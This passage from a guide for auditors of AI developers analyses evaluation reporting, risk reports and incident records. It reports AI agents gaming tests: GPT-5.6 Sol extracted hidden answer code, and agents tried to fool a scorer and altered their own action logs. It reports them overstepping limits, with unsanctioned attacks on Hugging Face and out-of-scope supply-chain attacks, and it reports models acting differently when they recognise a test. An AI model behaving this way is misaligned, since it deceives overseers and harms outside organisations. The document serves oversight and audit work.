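| Performance (3) | Average or maximum scores; the statistical uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline (5) | For a human baseline: who took part, how they scored and how the testers drew out their best performance. Without one: the reason, and another point of comparison |
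| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and the evidence for it; the results that would have changed it; expected performance in the near future; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; any notable disagreements |

The second criterion on threat relevance is especially important because a test can be better at ruling a danger out than at confirming it. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a hypothetical developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, a level science undergraduates can reach, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert laboratory skills. A score above 60% would be only minor evidence that the model has them, since multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. The developer also has to state whether it chose the threshold before or after running the test, because a company that has already seen the score can set the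 threshold just above it.

Some of the grading criteria address problems a reader might not suspect. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders recognised answers from models of their own family and gave them higher scores. They also found a published case in which a model scored higher on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them. Removing safeguards can damage a model's abilities, so an auditor who wants the highest score should ask for results from both versions.

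Developers can leave sensitive details out of the report without losing points if they give those details to an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report. Everything else has to be in the report itself, so a human baseline published in the original research paper does not count if the developer's report omits it.

STREAM assesses only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes its flaws clearly enough. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. STREAM also leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human participants, though such studies often resemble the real danger more closely than a list of questions does.

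Reed and colleagues applied the standard to OpenAI's o3 report, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report. At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were met at least partly in at least one report, and eight were met in full. The accounts of individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI's account of one o3 test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, but its account of another met only 8 of 22. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

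None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. All three lacked example questions, full details of elicitation, and a clear statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. Without the last two, an auditor cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing, or whether any plausible result would have made the developer call the model more dangerous.

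Anthropic's report on Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers could not see whether the questions required retrieving facts or planning. A test that short is also imprecise. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, and that doesn't account for any flaws in the questions.

These three reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, and all came out before STREAM existed, so the results are a poor guide to what developers publish now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time. Reed and both colleagues also helped write STREAM, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

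### Audit cards

STREAM has little on the relationship between the tester and the developer. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose disclosing this relationship along with the test method, in a separate document or within a system card. They drew on 25 papers about AI evaluation and interviews with 10 people who design, run or study such tests. Their template has three general principles and six specific features. They used it to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

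| Component | What the report should disclose | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | Reasons for the choice of methods and measures, and for how the testers read the results | 1.10 |
| Assumptions | What has to be true for the test to bear on real use | 0.56 |
| Limitations | What the evidence cannot support | 1.30 |
| Who | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What | The scope, purpose and type of test, and when its results will be out of date | 1.25 |
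| How | The procedure and the meaning of the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The kind of access to the model, and the time, money and computing power available | 0.35 |
| Integrity | How the developer chose the testers and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Independent checks, a way to request corrections, clear definitions and a summary | 1.10 |

None of the 20 reports received a 2 for access or integrity. Only three disclosed anything about integrity, mostly about the people hired to provide human baselines. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes scored zero on integrity. These organisations' terms of engagement matter most because readers look to them for independence.

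The average for review makes the reports look better than it should, because that feature also includes definitions and summaries. Only four reports stated whether anyone had checked their quality before publication. None stated what would make its results obsolete, such as further training or a change in how people use the model. Developers change models and safeguards often, so an auditor cannot assume that a test from six months ago still applies.

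Like STREAM, this scoring measures disclosure, not quality. A report could earn a 2 for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The sample also mixes outside testers' reports with developers' technical papers, some of which were never meant as audits, which may lower the averages. Still, the rules gave testers little reason to disclose more. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Only eight called for disclosures about integrity, and only two for disclosures about access and resources.

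### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) disclosed much more about its own position in the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol it published in June. Under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version, with the model's raw reasoning visible. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR informally understood that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

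METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it detected cheating.

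| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers were the same. Both of the other estimates lie outside the confidence interval around the lowest figure, which reflects uncertainty from the limited number of tasks but not uncertainty about the scoring rule. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

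Each way of counting suits a different purpose. A company deciding whether to give the model a long programming job needs working software, so it would want the cheating counted as failure. For someone worried about a model that pursues a goal by any available means, the ability to break into the test's hidden files is part of the danger. A developer could truthfully publish any of the three figures, and a reader who saw only one would not know the others existed.

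METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. An auditor who cites this conclusion as independent evidence is therefore relying partly on the developer's own test scores.

### No failures in 300 attempts

Suppose a system card reports no harmful answers in 300 independent attempts. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

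(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a published test finds no harmful answers in 300 attempts, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is about 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a failure. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but a test of this size cannot rule out a rate just under 1%. At 1%, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

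The result is also weaker than it looks if people can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of getting at least one. So a model with a perfect score in the test might still give a harmful answer to most people who tried 100 times. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such people would get one, the developer would need about 30,000 test attempts with no harmful answers.

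All this assumes that the attempts are independent, which an auditor should check. If the developer wrote 10 requests and reworded each 30 times, and the rewording made no difference to the model, the test counts as only about 10 attempts, and the upper bound would be 26%.

Neither the 1% nor the 63% carries over to attackers who adapt. The 1% bound applies to requests of the same kind as those in the test, and an attacker will look for other kinds. The 63% assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But an attacker drops what doesn't work and builds on what does, so later attempts may be much more likely to succeed. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or share it, and other people may then succeed on their first try. The 63% can also be too high. If a model fails every time on 1% of topics and never on the rest, someone who repeats a request on one of the other topics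 100 times will never succeed.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show why it is hard to extrapolate from a rate per attempt. In internal tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The corresponding figure for Gray Swan's competition attacks was 8.5%, even with safeguards enabled. The internal tests used GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, which OpenAI also used in training to make its models more resistant. Because the attacks differ, the gap does not measure how much adaptation helps an attacker, but an auditor would be unwise to predict one company's result from the other's.

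OpenAI has a better test for persistent attackers, which uses automated attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training, so the results are some evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar methods. But the test still came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and an outsider may think of an attack that its staff did not.

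### Models that recognise a test

A test result predicts a model's behaviour in ordinary use only to the extent that the model acts the same way when tested. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, running the test more times gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test but does not correct for that difference.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate under those instructions is 0.015%, which would normally be reassuring. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the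 maximum. Apollo could also read the model's reasoning on only two of its three days of testing. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, developers can treat the test much like one the model saw during training. It tried to reduce such reasoning by replaying tasks from its employees' real coding work, and it counted serious flags in these replays. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

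This is a sensible check, and auditors should ask other developers for the same one. OpenAI also had an AI judge try to tell the real session from the simulated one. The judge picked Astra's simulated session as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. However, the exclusion catches only awareness that the model writes down. Because Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the absence of such statements is weaker evidence that it was unaware than it would be for the older model.

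Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that correctly recognises a fake target may attack it while being unwilling to attack a real one. Auditors should be careful with this explanation, though. According to OpenAI's card, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated before acting outside their instructions in earlier security incidents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of the institute's routine cybersecurity evaluations, which had open internet access and some safety filters off.

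If a developer reports that a new model misbehaves less than its predecessor, training may have worked, or the model may have become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment partly reassuring because the misbehaviour was fairly overt and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might be more concerned if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot settle which explanation is right, and that doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

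### Outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

Independent results are most useful when they bear on a claim the developer has made about the same model. OpenAI made two broad claims about Astra in September 2026: that it had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, and that it was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, including at staying within its authorised scope. Outside testers' results have since supported the first claim but are mixed on the second.

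AISI tested the capability claim on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route through them. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In the results published in December, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. With 11 successes in 11 finished runs, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6 Astra's success rate under those conditions is about 76%.

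The test conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: the models' safeguards and one standard Windows protection were off, no security team was responding to the attack, and the systems lacked recent security updates. An unintended error in the network's configuration also let the models reach internal services from the start. However, AISI noted that a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could have improved the results. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the product, but it does not affect AISI's finding about what the underlying model can do.

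The security company Irregular found limits that Zero Energy did not. Irregular gave Astra tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, also without planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports substantial gains on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none at the highest level, Elite. An auditor learns more from the two tests together than from either alone, because a test that a model always passes doesn't show where its abilities stop.

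The evidence on behaviour is less consistent. The table shows how often each model misbehaved in five tests, so lower figures are better.

| Test | Who ran it | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked planted targets outside the task | OpenAI | None | 55.4% |
| Tried to get round a blocked command | OpenAI | None | 5% |
| Looked for a way round a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
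| Falsified data labels | Apollo Research | 0.17% | 36% |
| Completed an attack on the software supply chain | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The last row comes from AISI's report of 28 September. AISI tested Astra before its release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. In the simulation, which was like the one summarised in OpenAI's card, other language models produced the responses to Astra's actions, and earlier attempts at the task had failed. Under these conditions, Astra completed attacks on out-of-scope software projects in 29.2% of runs, while the older GPT-5.5 completed none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

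Much of AISI's account matches OpenAI's card, published 25 days earlier. OpenAI described the same kind of malicious behaviour, which more explicit instructions did not fully stop, and gave the same warning about awareness of the simulation. Both also reported that Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. In this test Astra was more likely to attack than the older models, but it was also more likely to ask for permission, which the older models never did, according to Help Net Security.

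The most important difference between OpenAI's card and AISI's post is how they compare Astra with earlier models. The card's summary of AISI's alignment tests gives no figures for earlier models, and in OpenAI's own tests of whether models obey restrictions, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol every time. AISI, by contrast, found that Astra attacked outside targets more often than previous OpenAI models, and the one-line description of the post on AISI's website leads with this finding. Someone who read only the card would have known that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, but not that its predecessor did so less often.

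Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI's planted targets were two services close to the assigned task, and its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. AISI's scenario required a longer series of steps against targets further away. A more capable model will also finish more of the attacks it starts, so a count of completed attacks measures ability as well as inclination. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate. The safest conclusion is that Astra's better behaviour in OpenAI's tests does not extend to every situation.

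The two accounts also give different rates for Astra. OpenAI's card gives 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%, while the later report gives 29.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error on 499 independent runs is about three percentage points. A stricter definition in the later report wouldn't explain it either, because counting only completed attacks should lower the rate. AISI may have used different scenarios, instructions or model versions for the two figures. An auditor could find out by asking AISI for the list of runs behind each figure, with the model version, the exact instructions and the rule for counting an attack.

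## Safety frameworks, risk reports and incident reports

An auditor needs criteria for judging a developer's conduct, and outsiders have agreed on very few for the most capable AI systems. Developers supply some themselves in their safety frameworks.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and to store the weights under a named security standard once a model scores above 60%. An auditor can take the threshold from the framework, the score from the system card and the date of the security upgrade from the company's records. If a model scored above 60% in March and the upgrade came in May, the developer broke its policy for two months. The auditor can report this without deciding whether 60% was the right threshold. The auditor can also spot a missing test more easily, because the developer has listed the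 tests it meant to run.

### What twelve frameworks commit their developers to

Few real frameworks are this specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons, so a company can identify exactly which scores or reasons it disputes.

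Under these criteria, a developer should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should choose measurable signs of danger, such as a test score, and set a measurable standard that its protections must meet if each sign appears. If a sign appears and the protections can't meet the standard, the developer should commit to pausing development or deployment.

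Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table's last column shows the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: protections and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
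| Analysis and evaluation: risk limits and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance has the largest gap, perhaps because companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. An external auditor of any of those seven may find that nobody inside the company has independently tested its safety controls.

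The frameworks' vague wording is as much of a problem as their gaps. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would act "as appropriate". An auditor can hardly find a breach of such a commitment. On this evidence, Stelling and colleagues are right to suggest that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than as a means of holding companies to account.

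The scoring criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included one of the study's co-authors, and they hold a young industry to standards that others took decades to develop. The team also scored what companies wrote, not what they do, so a company with a vague framework may still have excellent security. Anthropic's 34% therefore shows that it had given auditors more to check than its competitors had, but not that its models were safer.

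### When the developer rewrites the criteria

Anthropic later replaced the top-scoring framework with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

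Under the old pledge, an auditor had to establish whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate, which was hard, but the evidence was inside the company. Now the auditor also has to establish how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on other companies' unreleased models, and how large a lead counts as significant. If a competitor were close behind, Anthropic could continue with inadequate safeguards and still comply with its policy. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that companies that measure risk relative to competitors could weaken their standards together.

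There is a reasonable case for the change. A company that stops alone may only lose its position to a competitor with weaker protections, and a pledge the company no longer means to keep would mislead anyone who relied on it. In version 3.0, Anthropic also committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months that covers threats, evidence, protections and past decisions, and it aims to make outside review of these reports routine. Auditors therefore get more evidence but have fewer fixed commitments to check it against.

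An auditor should judge each decision by the policy in force when it was made. Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 existed by 11 February, so the older policy applies to it. Checking later decisions against the older text is also useful. If a release complies only with the new version, the rewrite made a practical difference, and the auditor can ask who approved it and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some other commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless the company publishes a change log with its reasons.

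### Risk reports as arguments

A developer can follow its framework fully and still release a dangerous model if the framework is poor. In a risk report, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Such reports are based on the safety case, which the nuclear and aviation industries have used for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

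A safety case has an objective, a scope, arguments and evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical AI model. Its objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The scope is a service open to anyone with a free account, where an AI assistant flags suspicious use. The developer argues that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and supports this with capability tests and outside red-teaming. The developer also states its assumptions, including how much the model might improve over the next year as people find better prompts and tools. If the model improves more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

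No test could directly show that the developer meets the objective. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to be 95% confident of meeting it. The conclusion therefore depends on a series of inferences from the test results, and an auditor can challenge each one separately. The developer may have tested the wrong abilities, or the tests may have missed abilities that a determined user could elicit.

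A safety case presumes that the system is unsafe, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. The developer also has to defend its framework. If it argues that a model is safe because it scored below a threshold, it must explain why that score shows the model is safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases create false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little hard evidence that they work. The person who writes a safety case usually wants the system approved, so the quality of the review matters a great deal.

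### Anthropic's pilot report

Anthropic tried the risk report format in October 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". The report covered internal and external use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they extended the conclusion to future models that met certain conditions.

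Bowman and colleagues begin their main argument with two general claims, that the models do not have consistent dangerous goals and that they cannot carry out complicated sabotage undetected. Bowman and colleagues were only moderately confident in these claims and did not think them sufficient, so they also examined the most plausible routes to harm one by one, such as a model that quietly does poor work on safety research or copies its own weights out of the company.

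Either general claim would make sabotage unlikely if it were true, but how much safety the second claim adds depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that each claim is wrong at 10%. If the claims fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If one flaw could defeat both, that chance could be as high as 10%. Such a flaw is possible because the evidence for both claims comes largely from tests, and a model that deliberately underperformed on tests might hide its goals as well as its abilities. An auditor should ask which evidence supports more than one claim, and what would remain of the argument without it.

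The conclusion is also stated in words rather than as a number. An auditor would want to know what probability "very low" means and which rating would stop a release.

### What METR saw and where it disagreed

METR has reviewed several of these reports with access to nonpublic material. The table covers its first three reviews: METR (2025) on the pilot report, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) on the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of AI systems automating research and development.

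| Report under review | What only METR saw | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Unredacted drafts; further evidence in writing and in conversation | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Evidence "generally clearly represented", though more analysis would help in places |
| Automated research and development, February 2026 | Five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version; a draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |

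For the pilot, METR compared the redacted and unredacted drafts and considered the redactions justified. It also interviewed an Anthropic employee to check some of the company's claims. Anthropic acknowledged that some weaknesses became clear only when METR asked about them, and that the review sped up some changes in its practices. A public reader could not have made these checks, and would have had no way to tell whether a missing passage weakened the argument.

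METR's criticism of the February report also makes its earlier agreement more credible, because readers have little reason to trust the approval of a reviewer that never objects. METR objected to the support the report gave for its conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, but an auditor who puts the burden of proof on the developer would treat an unsupported conclusion the same way as a false one.

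Readers also need to check which version of a report the reviewer saw, because the public text may differ until the company publishes its changes. METR reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and then the 3 March version, before Anthropic had updated the public text. METR also reviewed changes to the February risk report before they were published. It expected the public version to match those changes in content, though perhaps not in exact wording, and promised another review if any difference affected its opinions.

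Reviews also take time. Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some powers over the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not. METR's list of publications shows that it published a review of the section on misalignment on 20 October and another on automated research on 5 November. Before either review came out, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and referred readers to the August report for its verdict on misalignment. METR's review of that verdict came four weeks after the release.

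In the August report, Anthropic also revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a security blogger who read all 186 pages, notes that the company made the change after finding an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed before. Anyone who relied on the earlier rating had relied on a protection that was partly missing, and could not have discovered this by reading the earlier report carefully.

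### Three sets of records on one attack

Incidents allow a check on a developer's assurances that its own documents can't provide, because other people often have records of what happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. OpenAI first took responsibility in a statement on 21 July and added to it over the following week. Hugging Face published its own post-mortem. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published a joint investigation.

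*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes Hugging Face's post-mortem as shorter than OpenAI's report but more technical, with lines of code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's records of its own servers could show what the agents did but not why. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The outside investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents knew the attack was out of scope and unethical and joined in anyway.

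OpenAI had by far the most records, including its internal alerts and the models' training history, and also the most reason to present them favourably. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

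The investigators' handling of these records is a good example of audit work. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. They pointed out the limits of this sample, and OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent behind each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Starting from the messages allowed them to detect missing transcripts, much as a financial auditor checks unpaid invoices for unrecorded debts.

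The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model behind most of the attack. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a thorough investigation would need to run every model involved and search the training data. Without that access, the investigators could not establish how the behaviour arose in training, which was also outside the agreed scope. Nobody outside OpenAI has therefore checked its charts of how such behaviour grew during one training run.

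The volume of text was another problem, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its output, including a summary that did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. They found no lies in its output, but were not confident that they would have noticed any.

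OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest. It also removed some details of how the research model was trained and used. The report opens with a statement that, apart from marked cases, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its findings.

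### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal the test solutions. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the required answers. The agents believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

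An auditor would care whether the agents were trying to get the answers or to deceive the scorer. In the first case, better protection of the answers might have prevented the attack. In the second, the more important question is whether a developer can trust any automated check on its agents' work.

The accounts also seem to conflict over the records. OpenAI states that none of the agents' attempts to manipulate the record of their actions affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of their set, in which agents had altered the record of what they ran. All the cases they found were small and obvious tests. The two statements would be consistent if OpenAI's graders used a different log, but the investigators guessed that a scorer reading the agents' work would have used transcripts like theirs. They did not see OpenAI's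 report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. An auditor could settle the question by requesting the grader's log of one altered run and comparing it with the transcript and with network records that the agents could not have changed.

Forlini noted that OpenAI left out the instructions it gave the agents. METR and Redwood partly filled this gap. The instructions made clear that an agent had to use one particular flaw in the target software and would fail if it used another method, so the agents could not have misunderstood the rule. But the test's designers estimated that roughly 30–40% of the targets could not be broken using the specified flaw.

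The most damaging admissions in OpenAI's report concern its own response, which only OpenAI could describe. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack. Axios reported these missed signals in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. METR and Redwood did not examine the company's safeguards or its response, so an auditor has little evidence on either besides OpenAI's own admissions.

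### Testing the earlier statements

The table compares five claims from the July statement by OpenAI (2026), including its updates, with the later evidence.

| Claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July: OpenAI's benchmarks run "in a highly isolated environment" | Agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May. Agents in an ExploitGym run had administrator access to a shared service from 26 June | Contradicted |
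| 21 July: the models broke in to obtain test solutions | METR and Redwood found that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Disputed |
| 21 July: OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | An internal alert on 19 July led to the discovery, but Hugging Face had disclosed the attack three days earlier, and OpenAI had missed the significance of the June alert | True but incomplete |
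| 28 July: no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face | METR and Redwood attributed about 95% of the agents to the research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, but took OpenAI's word that it did not intend to release the research model | Partly confirmed |
| 28 July: OpenAI would review the incident with its safety committees under its safety framework | OpenAI reports that the investigation and repairs went through its safety governance process | Kept, on OpenAI's word |

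The July claim about upcoming models concerned only Hugging Face, so it was narrower than it may have sounded. OpenAI disclosed in August that on 19 July another internal model had regained administrator access to part of the company's own research systems. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI described as its next model, but had different later training. This does not make the July claim false, but a customer waiting for the next model would still have wanted to know about the incident.

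Hugging Face's records confirmed the central admission. When OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found traces of OpenAI's systems and of the same outside account. The two companies had different interests and worked from separate records, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than either company's statement alone.

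The incident also weakens an assurance from outside OpenAI. METR had been partly reassured because OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But OpenAI was missing other misbehaviour at the time. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, the same day agents in an OpenAI test first gained administrator access to the shared service. Since the research model did most of the damage in July, the incident is stronger evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than about GPT-5.6 Sol.

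OpenAI makes several new assurances in its technical report. It says its current monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in its products. One passage attributes this result to the ChatGPT set-up and another to Codex, its coding product, so an auditor should ask whether OpenAI ran one experiment or two. METR and Redwood thought the usual cybersecurity classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this.

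A monitor that catches an attack its designers have studied may still miss a new one. In October, according to METR's list of publications, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses.

Other promises are easier to check. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. It expects the teams on call to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor can ask when each serious alert occurred, when someone responded and when the work stopped. On 27 June, staff had an explanation for an alert and let the test continue, so the auditor should also read the reasons given for every alert that did not lead to a pause.

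## Patents as technical evidence

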